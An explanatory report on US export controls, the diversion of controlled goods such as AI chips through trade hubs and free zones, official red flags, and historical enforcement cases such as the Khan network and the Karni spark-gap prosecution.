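# Diversion of controlled technology through trade hubs and free zones, and whether tracking AI chips could stop it

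## Export controls, re-exports and free zones

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge may leave the country. Some cover weapons, and others cover dual-use items, such as microchips and machine tools, which have both civilian and military uses. Diversion is the delivery of a controlled item to an unauthorised user or country, or for an unauthorised use. Diverted goods often pass through a trade hub, an economy that re-exports a large share of what it imports, such as Singapore, Hong Kong or the United Arab Emirates.

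Since October 2022 the United States has applied export controls to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. US prosecutors allege that smugglers have since sent such chips to China by disguising the shipments as sales to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarises these cases. Some legislators and researchers have proposed a remedy called location verification, which is any method of confirming after sale that a chip is where it is supposed to be.

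### The list, the licence and the buyer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs US dual-use export controls under the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations include a control list that describes items by their technical characteristics and numbers each entry. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. Goods that BIS regulates but has not listed are labeled EAR99.

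According to Morrison Foerster, whether an exporter needs a licence generally depends on the item's classification, the destination country, the end user (the person or organisation that finally uses the item) and the end use. An unlisted pump that needs no licence when sold to a brewery may need one when sold to a missile factory. The exporter can classify the item by examining it, but relies largely on the buyer's word for the rest. BIS can therefore carry out end-use checks, sending officials to the buyer either before it issues a licence (a pre-license check) or after delivery (a post-shipment verification).

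BIS also restricts exports to buyers it names on published lists. The best known is the Entity List. Exporters legally need a licence to supply the parties on it, and BIS refuses many of the applications, although *De minimis Regulation*, a web page from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes the list as a prohibition. The Unverified List contains buyers whose good faith BIS could not confirm, usually because its officials could not complete an end-use check. Exporters may still supply these buyers with American goods, but they may not use licence exceptions, and they must get a signed statement about the end use before shipping goods that need no licence.

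A buyer on the Entity List can order under another name. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, sold to a customer called Central South CAD Center, which BIS described as an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, a listed institution. Cadence pleaded guilty in 2025 and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended this "Affiliates Rule" within two months, during trade talks with China, and set 10 November 2026 as the new effective date. Even in force, the rule would miss a front company (a firm that buys in its own name to hide the real end user) if the listed party held no shares in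 it.

### How US law applies to goods abroad

Unlike most customs rules, American export controls still apply to a product after it has left the country. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, covers everything in the United States, all goods of US origin wherever they are, and two classes of foreign-made goods. The exporter of an item within that scope, and everyone who later ships it on, must check whether a licence is required, but being in scope does not by itself make one necessary.

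One class of foreign-made goods consists of products with American parts inside. Here BIS applies a *de minimis* rule, a threshold below which it ignores the American share:

US share = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the finished foreign product

The threshold is 25 per cent for most destinations and 10 per cent for a few countries under the strictest controls, such as Iran. If a German machine sells for $1 million and contains $200,000 of controlled American parts, the American share is 20 per cent, so US law covers the machine when it is shipped to Iran but not to most other countries. The value of the parts counted can also change with the destination, because under BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* a part generally counts only if it would need a licence or a licence exception to go to the same country. For some sensitive goods, including powerful foreign-made computers with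 controlled American chips, BIS allows no exempt share for certain destinations.

In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments from South Korea. It had moved assembly and testing there after the US added a customer to the Entity List, and its compliance staff had wrongly concluded that this work made the equipment Korean in origin. Miller & Chevalier trace the error to a test of origin that is used in import law but not in the export regulations.

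The other class may contain no American parts. Under the foreign direct product rules, a foreign-made item falls under US law if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Each rule adds a condition about the destination or the end user. In June 2026 BIS penalised the German company Bosch about $36 million under a rule of this kind, over sensors and automotive software that two German subsidiaries had supplied to Huawei, a Chinese technology company on the US Entity List. For AI chips, the destination condition covers the whole world. Nvidia, the leading designer, has its most advanced chips made largely in Taiwan, so a chip that has never been in the United States can still need an American licence to be shipped onward.

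### One consignment, five terms

Suppose an American manufacturer sells twenty AI servers to a data-centre company in Malaysia. The cargo aircraft carrying them refuels in Tokyo, so the servers are in transit in Japan. In Singapore, handlers unload the crates and put them on a lorry to Malaysia. This is transshipment, the movement of goods through an intermediate country on the way to another, in this case with a change of vehicle. It is lawful unless it breaks a control. Neither stop changes the BIS licence requirements, because BIS treats an export that passes through other countries as an export to its final destination.

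Some months later, the Malaysian company ships five of the servers to a customer in Thailand. This is a re-export, meaning a shipment from the country that first received an item to another country, and the American rules apply again, now to the Thai destination and buyer. The company sells five more servers to another firm in Kuala Lumpur. This sale is an in-country transfer because the end user has changed, even though the servers cross no border and there is no customs declaration. A change in end use would also count as an in-country transfer, even if the servers did not move.

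All of this may be lawful. If the company then sends the remaining ten servers to Shenzhen without the necessary licence, that is diversion. The sale in Kuala Lumpur is also diversion if the buyer is a subsidiary of a Chinese company and nobody obtained a licence, even though those five servers never left the city. If the plan from the beginning was to send the ten to Shenzhen, American law treats them as an export to China from the day they left the United States, whatever destination the air waybill gave.

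### Why other states do not enforce American rules

The Malaysian company in the example has obligations under US law, but Malaysian customs officers enforce Malaysian law. Unless that law also controls the item or the buyer, they treat a server bound for China as ordinary cargo. Under the US regulations, complying with one country's rules does not excuse anyone from complying with another's, and BIS commits to conducting its checks abroad in line with the host country's laws as far as possible.

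States do enforce export controls that they have agreed on together. The main forums for such agreement are the United Nations Security Council, whose sanctions bind all members, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that agrees common lists of arms and dual-use goods by consensus. Russia can block decisions in either. In the Hinrich Foundation's *Two (maybe three) things transshipment ports need to know* (2025), the trade lawyer Eugene Lim calls both effectively moribund since Russia invaded Ukraine. In their place, the United States has used its own controls and arrangements among allies. Lim says the purpose of controls has also shifted from preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction to denying a rival strategic technology, a purpose on which there is no general agreement.

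Hubs have commercial reasons to stay neutral on export controls. Their business depends on treating all customers alike, and China, a large customer of most hubs, now has extraterritorial controls and anti-boycott rules too. Lim suggests that hubs might limit new export-control laws mainly to those against weapons of mass destruction. But he also warns them against becoming safe havens for evasion, and says one principle they could adopt is to give effect to the interests of the party where a technology originates. This is a lawyer's advice, not government policy. A hub that ignores American controls risks losing access to American technology, but enforcing them means taking a side. Most hubs already have some export-control law of their own, though its reach varies.

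The United States makes up for the missing cooperation mainly by pressuring companies, which it can fine or cut off from American goods. It also pressures governments. In November 2026, BIS threatened to impose import restrictions and further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion of its newest chip rule.

### What a free zone is in law

Many hubs contain free zones, areas where goods are treated as outside the country's customs territory for duties and many formalities. The modern form dates from 1959, when Ireland opened one at Shannon. In *Addressing challenges related to Customs controls in free zones*, Polner and Kagawa (2018), two World Customs Organization (WCO) officials, put the number of zones at over 3,000 in 135 countries, a figure that goes back to a 2008 study.

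The Revised Kyoto Convention, the WCO's treaty on customs procedures, gives free zones a narrower exemption from the law than people commonly assume. Under its *Specific Annex D* (2008), goods in a free zone are outside the customs territory "insofar as import duties and taxes are concerned". Polner and Kagawa conclude that every other border function, including inspection and seizure, should continue inside the zone. The annex also gives customs officers the right to check goods there at any time.

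Some countries read the definition as placing the zone outside the customs territory, and some deny their customs service any jurisdiction over the goods there. *Free Trade Zones, Trans-shipment and Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2025), a note from the secretariat of CITES, the endangered-species treaty, cites 2019 WCO research that treats this "extraterritorial" reading as a mistake. The research also found that customs services played only a limited part in running zones because they lacked the authority. The reading has a precedent in the convention's original free-zone annex, published in the United Nations' *International Convention on the Simplification and Harmonization of Customs Procedures* (1979), which described such goods as "not subject to the usual Customs control". The present definition omits those words. The present annex binds few states, because governments can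 join the convention without accepting it, and very few of the 115 parties in 2018 had accepted it.

Traders have considerable freedom even in a zone that follows the annex exactly. Owners may repack goods, split or combine consignments, and sell them within the zone. Goods may stay indefinitely except in unusual cases, whereas in a customs warehouse, which is more closely supervised, the authorities set a maximum period and must approve the stock accounts. The annex recommends that customs require no separate declaration for goods arriving from abroad if the accompanying documents already contain the information, and no further information when the goods leave directly for another country. Honest distributors want these freedoms, but the same rules allow a consignment to change owner, packaging and destination with little official record beyond the trader's own papers.

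Nothing in the definition suspends export controls, which are not duties. A host country's own controls and sanctions apply in its zones unless its legislation exempts the zones, and the annex lets a zone refuse restricted goods on grounds of public security. American re-export rules also apply there, since they attach to the item wherever it is. If one tenant of a Dubai free zone sells a server to another, that is an in-country transfer, as it would be elsewhere in Dubai. Goods in the United States' own foreign-trade zones are likewise subject to its export regulations.

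### Controls on AI chips since 2022

In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for advanced AI chips going to China. A year later it revised the performance limits. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that it also added a worldwide requirement based on where the buyer has its headquarters. Under this requirement, which BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms has applied since 17 November 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the world into three tiers for licensing, but in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming refusal of applications to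 sell some chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China and began considering them case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States and proof of sufficient domestic supply. Since 19 November 2026 BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to carry a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

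Until that day, an exporter could send the most advanced chips to Singapore or Malaysia without a licence if the buyer had no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country and no other restriction on the end user or end use applied. A false statement about the end user was enough to keep a shipment out of the licensing system.

### Moving a chip and renting its computing power

A Chinese developer can also use an American chip that never enters China. A data centre in Malaysia can buy the chips and rent out computing time to engineers in Shenzhen, who send it their work over the internet. The regulations define an export as the shipment or transmission of an item, and a rented chip stays where it is. So from November 2023 a supplier needed a licence to sell a thousand chips in Singapore to a Chinese firm's subsidiary, but the law was much less clear about a local operator renting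 those chips to the subsidiary. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would expressly bring remote access under export-control law.

BIS (2026) said its November rule would bring the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipment. The rule requires a licence for the chips themselves when the supplier knows they will provide significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. How far earlier remote rentals were lawful remains in dispute; Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the government's assertions on this point contestable. Counting the chips in a data centre would not detect such rentals, because the chips stay at their declared address.

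## How a shipment is diverted through a trade hub

Most of a planned diversion looks like an ordinary sale. The goods leave the exporting country openly, for a destination the seller can legally ship to, and the only false statement so far is about who will use them. The maker, distributor, freight forwarders (firms that book transport and prepare shipping papers), banks and customs services each handle part of the transaction and see little of the rest.

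### From the order to the onward shipment

An end user that cannot buy directly may set up a front company in the hub or pay an existing trader there to order on its behalf. The distributor learns that company's name, address and registration and the quantity it wants, but not who asked for the order or whose money will pay for it. The chip designer may know even less, because it sells many of its products to server builders, which often sell through distributors. The buyer's bank sees a payment from one electronics firm to another. It can check both names against sanctions lists, but it never sees the goods. *Improving Governance and Tackling Crime in Free-Trade Zones* (Moiseienko, Reid and Chase, 2020), a study for the British think tank RUSI funded by Philip Morris International, found that banks must report suspicious activity but that regulators seldom explain what it looks like in a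 free zone.

The distributor then asks who will use the goods. The buyer signs an end-use statement naming itself or a local data centre. The distributor can look up the company, telephone it and visit the address, but these checks don't reveal what the buyer intends, and a front company may have a real office and a history of honest purchases. Customs officers in the exporting country receive a declaration of the goods, their value and the consignee (the party due to receive them). If the consignee is not on a restricted-party list and the goods need no licence for that destination, the officers have little reason to stop them. The forwarder has the same names and a short description of the cargo, but usually not the end-use statement.

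When the consignment arrives, the carrier reports delivery and the seller considers the sale complete. The hub's customs officers have the cargo documents and could open the crates, but Moiseienko and colleagues judge that widespread inspection in free zones is not feasible without disrupting the flow of goods. An officer who opened a crate at this point would probably find what the papers describe.

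Next, the buyer changes the papers, often by selling the goods to a second company, which may belong to the same people, or else by giving the goods a new description. Free-zone rules permit repacking, and traders there also have the opportunity to relabel goods, mix them with lawful cargo and forge documents such as bills of lading (the carrier's receipts for cargo). Moiseienko and colleagues cite a long-running scheme that moved controlled vacuum pumps to Iran through a free zone in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The people involved gave a false final destination and declared the pumps as low-value "spare parts". The maker and the distributor do not see this stage, and a local bank sees only one local company paying another.

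The second company can hire its own forwarder for the onward shipment, who sees only the new papers. The hub's customs service may hold both the arrival and departure papers, but the company names, descriptions and dates differ, so an officer would need a reason to compare them. Customs officers at the final destination see only goods arriving from the hub. The original end-user statement, which would expose the diversion, is in the distributor's files, usually in another country.

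If the buyer decides to divert the goods only after installing them, even that statement was true when the distributor collected it.

### Why hubs attract the trade

The first reason to divert goods through a hub is its large volume of legitimate trade. Moiseienko and colleagues cite 2018 figures that put the share of Dubai's trade passing through free zones at about 41 per cent, and they say Singapore's port is estimated to be the world's largest for transshipment. A crate of servers attracts no notice when it leaves either place, though it might if it left an economy that seldom re-exports electronics.

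Forming a company is also easy. Global Financial Integrity, an illicit-finance research group, counts 45 free zones in the UAE, plus two financial free zones, and notes that foreigners can own companies there outright. The zones compete for business and keep their own company registers, with different requirements. In 2020 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, warned that founders could exploit these differences. UAE zones may also suit people who want to trade through a company they control but whose directors are nominees, lending only their names. In its own risk assessment, the UAE rated 85 per cent of free-zone companies as inherently high-risk, compared with about 56 per cent of all companies in the country. The FATF objected that such ratings did not help officials decide which companies to examine first.

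Light paperwork in free zones suits the host government as well as the trader. Moiseienko and colleagues rank a government's reasons for policing its zones. Dangerous goods that enter the country come first, then goods that leak untaxed onto the local market, then illegal goods that do no local harm, such as wildlife products bound elsewhere. Other goods in transit come last. A server on its way to China belongs in this last group. It earns the hub handling fees and harms nobody there.

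A hub near the buyer shortens the final leg, and neighbours usually have established trading links. The United States has repeatedly sanctioned people and firms linked to the UAE for helping Iran, which lies across the Gulf, while people the RUSI team interviewed in Singapore named North Korea as their concern. But goods can also be diverted through a hub far from the buyer. The network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad, moved European goods through Dubai to customers as far apart as Libya and North Korea.

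### When diversion pays

A trader who diverts goods for money has to weigh the resale premium against the chance and cost of being caught. In its simplest form, diversion is profitable on average when

(1 − p) × G > p × L

where p is the probability that the authorities catch the consignment, G is the trader's gain if it gets through and L is the trader's loss if it does not. The same condition can be written as p < G ÷ (G + L), which gives the highest risk of capture that the trader can bear.

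In this invented example, a trader buys a server for $300,000, spends $20,000 on the hub company, freight and commissions, and resells the server in the restricted market for $420,000, a gain of $100,000. If the authorities catch the shipment, the trader loses the $320,000 already spent and suffers a penalty equivalent to $480,000, a total of $800,000. Diversion is profitable on average if the chance of being caught is below 100,000 ÷ (100,000 + 800,000), or about 11 per cent. The trader can expect to make $55,000 a server if that chance is 5 per cent, and to lose $35,000 if it is 15 per cent.

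The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. A control that makes chips scarcer in China also raises the reward for smuggling them, and if the resale price rises to $540,000, the trader can tolerate a 22 per cent risk. If the penalty falls on a front company with no assets and its owners are out of reach, the trader can lose only the $320,000 and can tolerate a 24 per cent risk. The tolerable risk is higher still if the end user pays in advance and bears the loss of the goods. Raising the chance of seizure, or of prosecuting the people behind the company, would deter such a trader far more than a larger statutory fine, which would have little effect.

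Nobody can observe p directly, because the authorities count only the shipments they catch. The inequality also fits commercial smugglers better than state buyers, because a weapons programme that needs a particular part may pay any price for it.

The economics of tariff evasion are similar. A White House report of August 2026 describes how exporters route Chinese goods through third countries and claim a false origin to profit from the difference between two US tariff rates. The saving on $1 billion of goods can reach hundreds of millions of dollars, enough to pay for warehouses, repackaging and light assembly, and firms in the intermediate countries earn fees at each step. The report's evidence is about tariffs, not export controls. American officers can inspect the rerouted goods when they arrive in the United States, but they cannot inspect a diverted chip at its destination. Even for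 goods that officers can inspect, the five estimates of the trade that the report compares range from about $40 billion to $303 billion a year, partly because they use different definitions.

### Whether free zones add to the risk

A port can be busy, close to the buyer and an easy place to register a company without being a free zone. The main statistical evidence that zones themselves matter comes from a 2018 study of counterfeit goods by the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income economies, and the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO). The study combines an estimate of the value of fakes that each economy exported with an academic database of nearly 3,000 zones, both for 2011 to 2013. The estimate draws on half a million customs seizures, according to Just Style's *Free trade zones used to traffic counterfeit goods*. An OECD official said at a congressional briefing, recorded in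 the U.S. Helsinki Commission's *Free-Trade Zones* (2018), that the team had relied on the academic database because no standard data existed.

The EUIPO's chief economist, Wajsman (2018), in *Trade in Counterfeit Goods And Free Trade Zones*, sets out the model, which in words is

ln(value of fakes) = constant + zone measure + controls + year effect + error

The zone measure and the controls are also in logarithms. The controls include an economy's total exports, income per person, corruption and bureaucratic procedures. On average, one additional zone is associated with a 5.9 per cent higher value of counterfeit exports. That value is 0.29 per cent higher for each 1 per cent more firms in the zones, and 0.21 per cent higher for each 1 per cent more employees.

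The model cannot establish Wajsman's conclusion that the number and size of zones significantly affect the trade in fakes. It uses a single zone measure for each economy across all three years, so it compares economies with many zones to economies with few, not the same economy before and after a zone opened. It also leaves out country effects, which would account for lasting differences such as a good harbour or a large consumer-goods industry. Either could lead to both more zones and more fakes. Customs officers may also search cargo from economies with many zones more often, and so find more fakes. At the U.S. Helsinki Commission briefing, Clay Fuller, a researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, called the evidence preliminary and said experts could not even agree on the number of zones in the world, with estimates between 3,000 and 5,000.

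Even a firm finding about counterfeits might not apply to AI chips. Some free zones contain factories that make counterfeits, and counterfeits are illegal in most places they pass through. A diverted chip is genuine, comes from outside the zone and may be legal to own in the hub.

Moiseienko and colleagues see weaknesses in how governments supervise zones, but they are more cautious than the counterfeit study. They point out that smugglers may use zones simply because zones are busy. In Singapore, it is almost impossible to tell whether smugglers are drawn by the zones themselves or by the volume of trade, since most transshipment can take place only in a free zone. Ports such as Genoa, Liverpool and Montreal have long histories of organised crime without being zones. Seizure records are also inconclusive. A WCO analysis of 626 zone-related seizures between 2011 and 2018 recorded mainly drugs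 and counterfeits. It had categories for weapons (17 seizures) and machinery (11), but none for dual-use goods. Customs officers also usually record which country a foreign shipment came from, but not which zone.

The FATF's 2010 report *Money Laundering Vulnerabilities of Free Trade Zones* called the zones a money laundering and terrorist financing threat and supported this with cases. A decade later, it was still the FATF's only report on the subject. In one of its cases, a trading company in a Curaçao zone took in dollars from drug sales and sold them to other businesses that needed the currency. Such cases show that criminals have used zones, but not how often, or whether they would have managed as well elsewhere.

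The evidence for dual-use goods also consists of individual cases, such as the vacuum pumps and a group of Chinese nationals in a Shanghai zone who used fraudulent licences to export relabelled goods to Iran. CRDF Global's *Benefits and Challenges of Special Economic Zones* describes zones as frequent transshipment points for weapons programmes but doesn't compare them with ordinary ports. Zones probably make diversion easier. How much diversion would remain if a hub abolished them is unknown, and the hub's volume and location would still help diverters.

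In October 2019 the OECD adopted a recommendation on transparency in free zones to address abuses including smuggling, fraud, money laundering and the spread of weapons (OECD, 2019). It asks governments to let officials inspect goods in a zone at any time, to obtain the identity of the owners and clients behind them, and to check cargo more strictly if it comes from zones that ignore a voluntary code of conduct. These measures would help counter changes to a shipment's owner and papers in the hub. However, the OECD (2025) lists only its 38 members and the European Union as adherents, so Singapore, Malaysia, Hong Kong and the UAE have not committed to the recommendation.

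Progress among the adherents is uneven. Twenty of the 39 answered the OECD's survey, and twelve of these had zones or laws that the recommendation covered. All twelve reported adequate powers of inspection, mostly under laws older than the recommendation. Only six said they required firms to be physically present in the zone and to tell the authorities who their clients were. Barcelona was the first zone to be certified under the code.

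### The official red flags

The United States relies on sellers to do much of the work of detecting diversion. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) adds eleven warning signs for AI chips to the agency's older "Know Your Customer" guidance. Two are that the customer bought no advanced chips before the controls of October 2022, or bought far more after them. Several concern addresses: a large order for a private home; an end user whose address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company; a customer who shares an address with a party on a US restricted list; and an address in a country to which exporting the chips requires a licence.

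Other signs are a company that has almost no online presence, or whose English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language, and a consignee whose normal business would have no use for a large number of AI chips. It is also a sign if the seller cannot find out where the buyer will install the equipment or where the buyer's parent company is headquartered. The last two signs, which are specific to computing, are a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers, and a cloud provider that cannot confirm its users are headquartered outside China.

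BIS also recommends seven checks, mainly for new customers. They include finding out when the customer was incorporated and who owns it, obtaining a detailed end-user certificate, and asking the data centre to confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the equipment. Data centres with infrastructure for more than 10 megawatts of servers deserve extra attention because they could supply a foreign developer with large-scale computing power. Sellers are not allowed to avoid awkward questions to stay ignorant of the answers.

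Many honest customers would trigger some of these warnings. Demand for AI computing surged soon after October 2022, so a legitimate cloud company may well be new, or have bought its first advanced chips since then. A careful diverter can also supply most of the requested statements. It is harder to lie about power and cooling, because a visitor can check them, and BIS describes site visits or independent audits as best practice. But the operator of a data centre with ample power may still sell its servers later, and the guidance sets no schedule for repeat visits.

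## Tips, undercover work and intelligence

A seller looking for red flags sees only what the buyer chooses to show, but other people know more, such as the broker who placed the order or a rival who lost the sale. Governments have uncovered diversion through informants, spies and agents posing as traders. They have also uncovered it by tracing parts found in captured weapons, as in the last of the four older cases below.

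### The VAX computers, 1983

The Soviet Union used dummy firms in the West to buy equipment it could not order openly. In *Technology for Peace* (1984), CIA director William Casey counted about 300 firms operating from more than 30 countries in diversion schemes, and thought there were probably many more. He named one trader, Richard Mueller. A US grand jury had indicted Mueller in 1979 over chip-making equipment shipped to the Eastern bloc, and the Commerce Department had barred him from dealing in American exports.

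In 1983 Mueller's name appeared on the papers for a shipment of VAX computers, made by the Digital Equipment Corporation of Massachusetts. *U.S. Fines Digital $1.5 Million* (Kilborn, 1984) described similar machines as general-purpose minicomputers, priced from $250,000, that could help track missiles if connected to other advanced equipment. A New York company had lawfully sent the shipment to an affiliate in South Africa. From there it went by sea to northern Europe, on the way to the Soviet Union.

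American officials told West German customs about the cargo. According to TIME's *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg*, the warning came one day before the container ship *Elgaren* was due in Hamburg for a seven-hour stop. A judge refused a search warrant for lack of evidence, but an appeals panel reversed the decision as the ship's departure approached. Customs officers detained the equipment on 9 November, according to the US Treasury secretary's letter thanking the West German finance minister (Regan, 1983, *Letter to Gerhard Stoltenberg from Donald T. Regan*).

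More of the consignment had gone on to Sweden. The Press' *Computer probe* (1983) reported that police and customs officers watched four crates in the port of Helsingborg over a weekend, while two American agents went to South Africa to investigate. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983) reported that the Swedes held the equipment one hour before it was due to leave. It described the equipment as a complete missile guiding system, a much bigger claim than Kilborn's.

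By early 1984 the two countries had seized several VAX computers and 30 tons of related equipment. Casey called this a success, but added that "much larger quantities" had already reached the Soviet Union through Mueller's firms and others like them. The seizures came more than four years after Mueller's indictment.

The best-known penalty of the period was a $1.5 million fine, then a record, which the Commerce Department imposed on Digital in September 1984 for other sales. Digital's West German subsidiary had sold computers to one of Mueller's companies between August 1981 and January 1983. Digital denied wrongdoing and said it had not realised at first that Mueller controlled the buyer. Kilborn reported that investigators thought the company blameless in the November shipment, but after the seizures the department had still made it apply for a licence for every export. Mueller was still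 wanted for questioning.

### The Khan network, 2003

A. Q. Khan's network, which used Dubai as its trading base, sold Libya equipment for enriching uranium, mainly gas centrifuges, which spin at high speed to separate the form of uranium needed for a bomb. Khan's associate in Dubai, B. S. A. Tahir, ordered aluminium centrifuge parts from Scomi Precision Engineering, a workshop in Shah Alam, Malaysia. The workshop sent four consignments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. In a report of February 2004, the Malaysian police valued the contract at 13 million ringgit, about $3.4 million, and said the company had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

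The lead came from espionage. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, said in a February 2004 speech that American spies, working with British colleagues, had penetrated the network over several years. In October 2003 they knew that parts from the workshop were on a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, bound from Dubai to Libya. At the German government's request, the owner sent the ship to Taranto, Italy, where officials removed five containers.

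The seizure came ten months after the workshop's first consignment but about six years after the network's first deliveries to Libya, which the International Atomic Energy Agency dated to 1997. In December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme, and it then surrendered far more equipment than the ship had carried. Libya had begun secret talks with Britain and the United States months before the seizure, so it is hard to know how much the seizure contributed to its decision.

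Few of the network's members faced heavy penalties. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him the next day, although he remained under house arrest until 2009. Malaysia detained Tahir without trial and released him in 2008. A Swiss court convicted three engineers from one family, the Tinners, in 2012, but none went back to prison because they had already served enough time in custody or received a suspended sentence. One of them, Urs Tinner, had worked at the Malaysian factory and said he had helped the CIA. The Swiss government had ordered many of the case files destroyed in 2007, partly because they contained weapon designs.

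Intelligence agencies also had to choose between watching and acting. An early seizure might have stopped only one shipment and warned the rest of the network. Waiting let the agencies identify the workshops and the people in charge, but Libya kept receiving equipment while they waited. Outsiders cannot easily judge the choice because the agencies have not published what they knew in each year.

### Asher Karni's spark gaps, 2003

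The best court record of a diversion exposed by a tip concerns triggered spark gaps, a type of high-speed electrical switch. Hospitals use them in machines that break up kidney stones, but they can also detonate nuclear weapons. The U.S. Department of Justice's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators and other commodities* (2005) describes what Asher Karni, an electronics trader in Cape Town, admitted when he pleaded guilty.

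Karni's customer was Humayun Khan, a dealer in Islamabad (not to be confused with A. Q. Khan). In March 2003 Karni bought a controlled oscilloscope, an instrument that displays electrical signals, from a New York firm. He had it sent to Cape Town and soon re-exported it to Pakistan without the required licence. In June, Khan asked him for spark gaps. The French sales representative of Perkin Elmer, the manufacturer, told Karni that he would need a US licence and would have to certify that the spark gaps would stay in South Africa and have no nuclear use. Karni declined the order at first, but Khan persuaded him to keep looking, and he turned to a broker in New Jersey.

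In July 2003 an anonymous source told US agents that Karni was trying to obtain 200 spark gaps for Pakistan through the broker. The source also gave the agents the intended route before any of the switches had left the country. Perkin Elmer agreed to disable the switches. In October the agents followed the first 66 from the United States to Karni's company in South Africa, and then through the United Arab Emirates to Pakistan.

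The tip came four months after the first oscilloscope shipment. It did not immediately stop Karni's other business, and he diverted two more oscilloscopes in August. On 11 December, American agents searched the broker's offices while South African police searched Karni's. The searches mainly recovered emails and documents. Agents arrested Karni when he landed in Denver on 1 January 2004. He received 36 months in prison, below the guideline range of 87 to 108 months, because he had helped the investigation. In April 2005 a grand jury indicted Humayun Khan.

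The manufacturer's questions had made Karni hesitate. They also left him in no doubt that the sale was illegal, which later helped to prove his guilt. But once he had a domestic broker, only someone who knew about the order could connect it with Pakistan.

### Mayrow General Trading, 2006 to 2008

American investigators reached Mayrow General Trading, a company in Dubai, by examining how US-made goods had ended up in improvised bombs used against soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan. The National's *US charges Dubai firms over illicit Iran exports* traces the charges against Dubai firms to a 2006 case, in which the United States accused Mayrow of diverting goods to Iran that ended up in such bombs, and to the two-year investigation that followed.

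In September 2008 prosecutors in Miami announced charges against eight people and eight companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sixteen Foreign Nationals and Corporations Indicted* (2008) lists goods including 12,000 microcontrollers, more than 5,000 integrated circuits, about 345 satellite-navigation units and 120 field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips that a buyer can configure after manufacture. The alleged routes to Iran ran through the UAE, Malaysia, Singapore, England and Germany. The department said troops had found the same types of microcontroller in bombs in Iraq, but this did not prove that Mayrow had handled any particular chip recovered there.

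The prosecutors also accused the network of making false statements to US agencies. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that studies nuclear proliferation, the network's operators allegedly lied on end-user declarations and held posts in several related companies in the UAE.

The government's announcement reported no arrests or recovered stock. The conspiracy charges carried up to five years in prison and the embargo charges up to twenty, but most of the people charged were out of reach. Export Law Blog's *Federal Indictment Targets Mayrow Network Exports to Iran* (2008) mocked BIS for announcing that it had broken up a ring when the main development was an indictment. The administrative measures took effect sooner. BIS put more than 100 parties around the world on the Entity List the same month, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Additional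 U.S. Actions Against Iran’s Proliferation Activities* (2008).

Dubai and Malaysia both figured in the Khan and Mayrow cases. The UAE adopted an export-control law in 2007 and Malaysia followed in 2010.

### Undercover purchases and controlled deliveries

US prosecutors in a criminal export case generally have to prove that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. Shipping papers seldom prove this, because a trader can claim to have believed the customer. Undercover agents collect this proof by posing as suppliers or brokers. They wait for a suspect's enquiry, explain that the item needs a licence, and record the response. A suspect who then proposes a false destination gives them evidence of intent. The agents may take a deposit, which reveals a bank account, and arrange to meet the suspect in a country willing to extradite.

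American agents caught Amir Ardebili, an Iranian buyer of military components, in an undercover operation that the journalist John Shiffman describes in *Operation Shakespeare* (2014). Agents posing as arms dealers negotiated with Ardebili, met him in Tbilisi, Georgia, in October 2007, and recorded the meeting. Georgia arrested and extradited him, and in 2009 a US court sentenced him to five years in prison. Investigators used his laptop to find further leads on American suppliers. Defendants in such cases sometimes argue entrapment, which in American law requires that the government induced the crime and that the defendant was not already disposed to commit it. Agents therefore usually let the suspect make the first request.

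In a controlled delivery, the authorities let a suspect shipment continue under surveillance to find out who receives it. Customs and police forces developed the technique mainly against drug trafficking. The UN convention against transnational organised crime, adopted in 2000, recognises that officers may leave the goods intact, or remove or replace them in whole or in part. In Karni's case, the agents chose to disable the goods, so the parcel still looked convincing at a glance but its contents were harmless.

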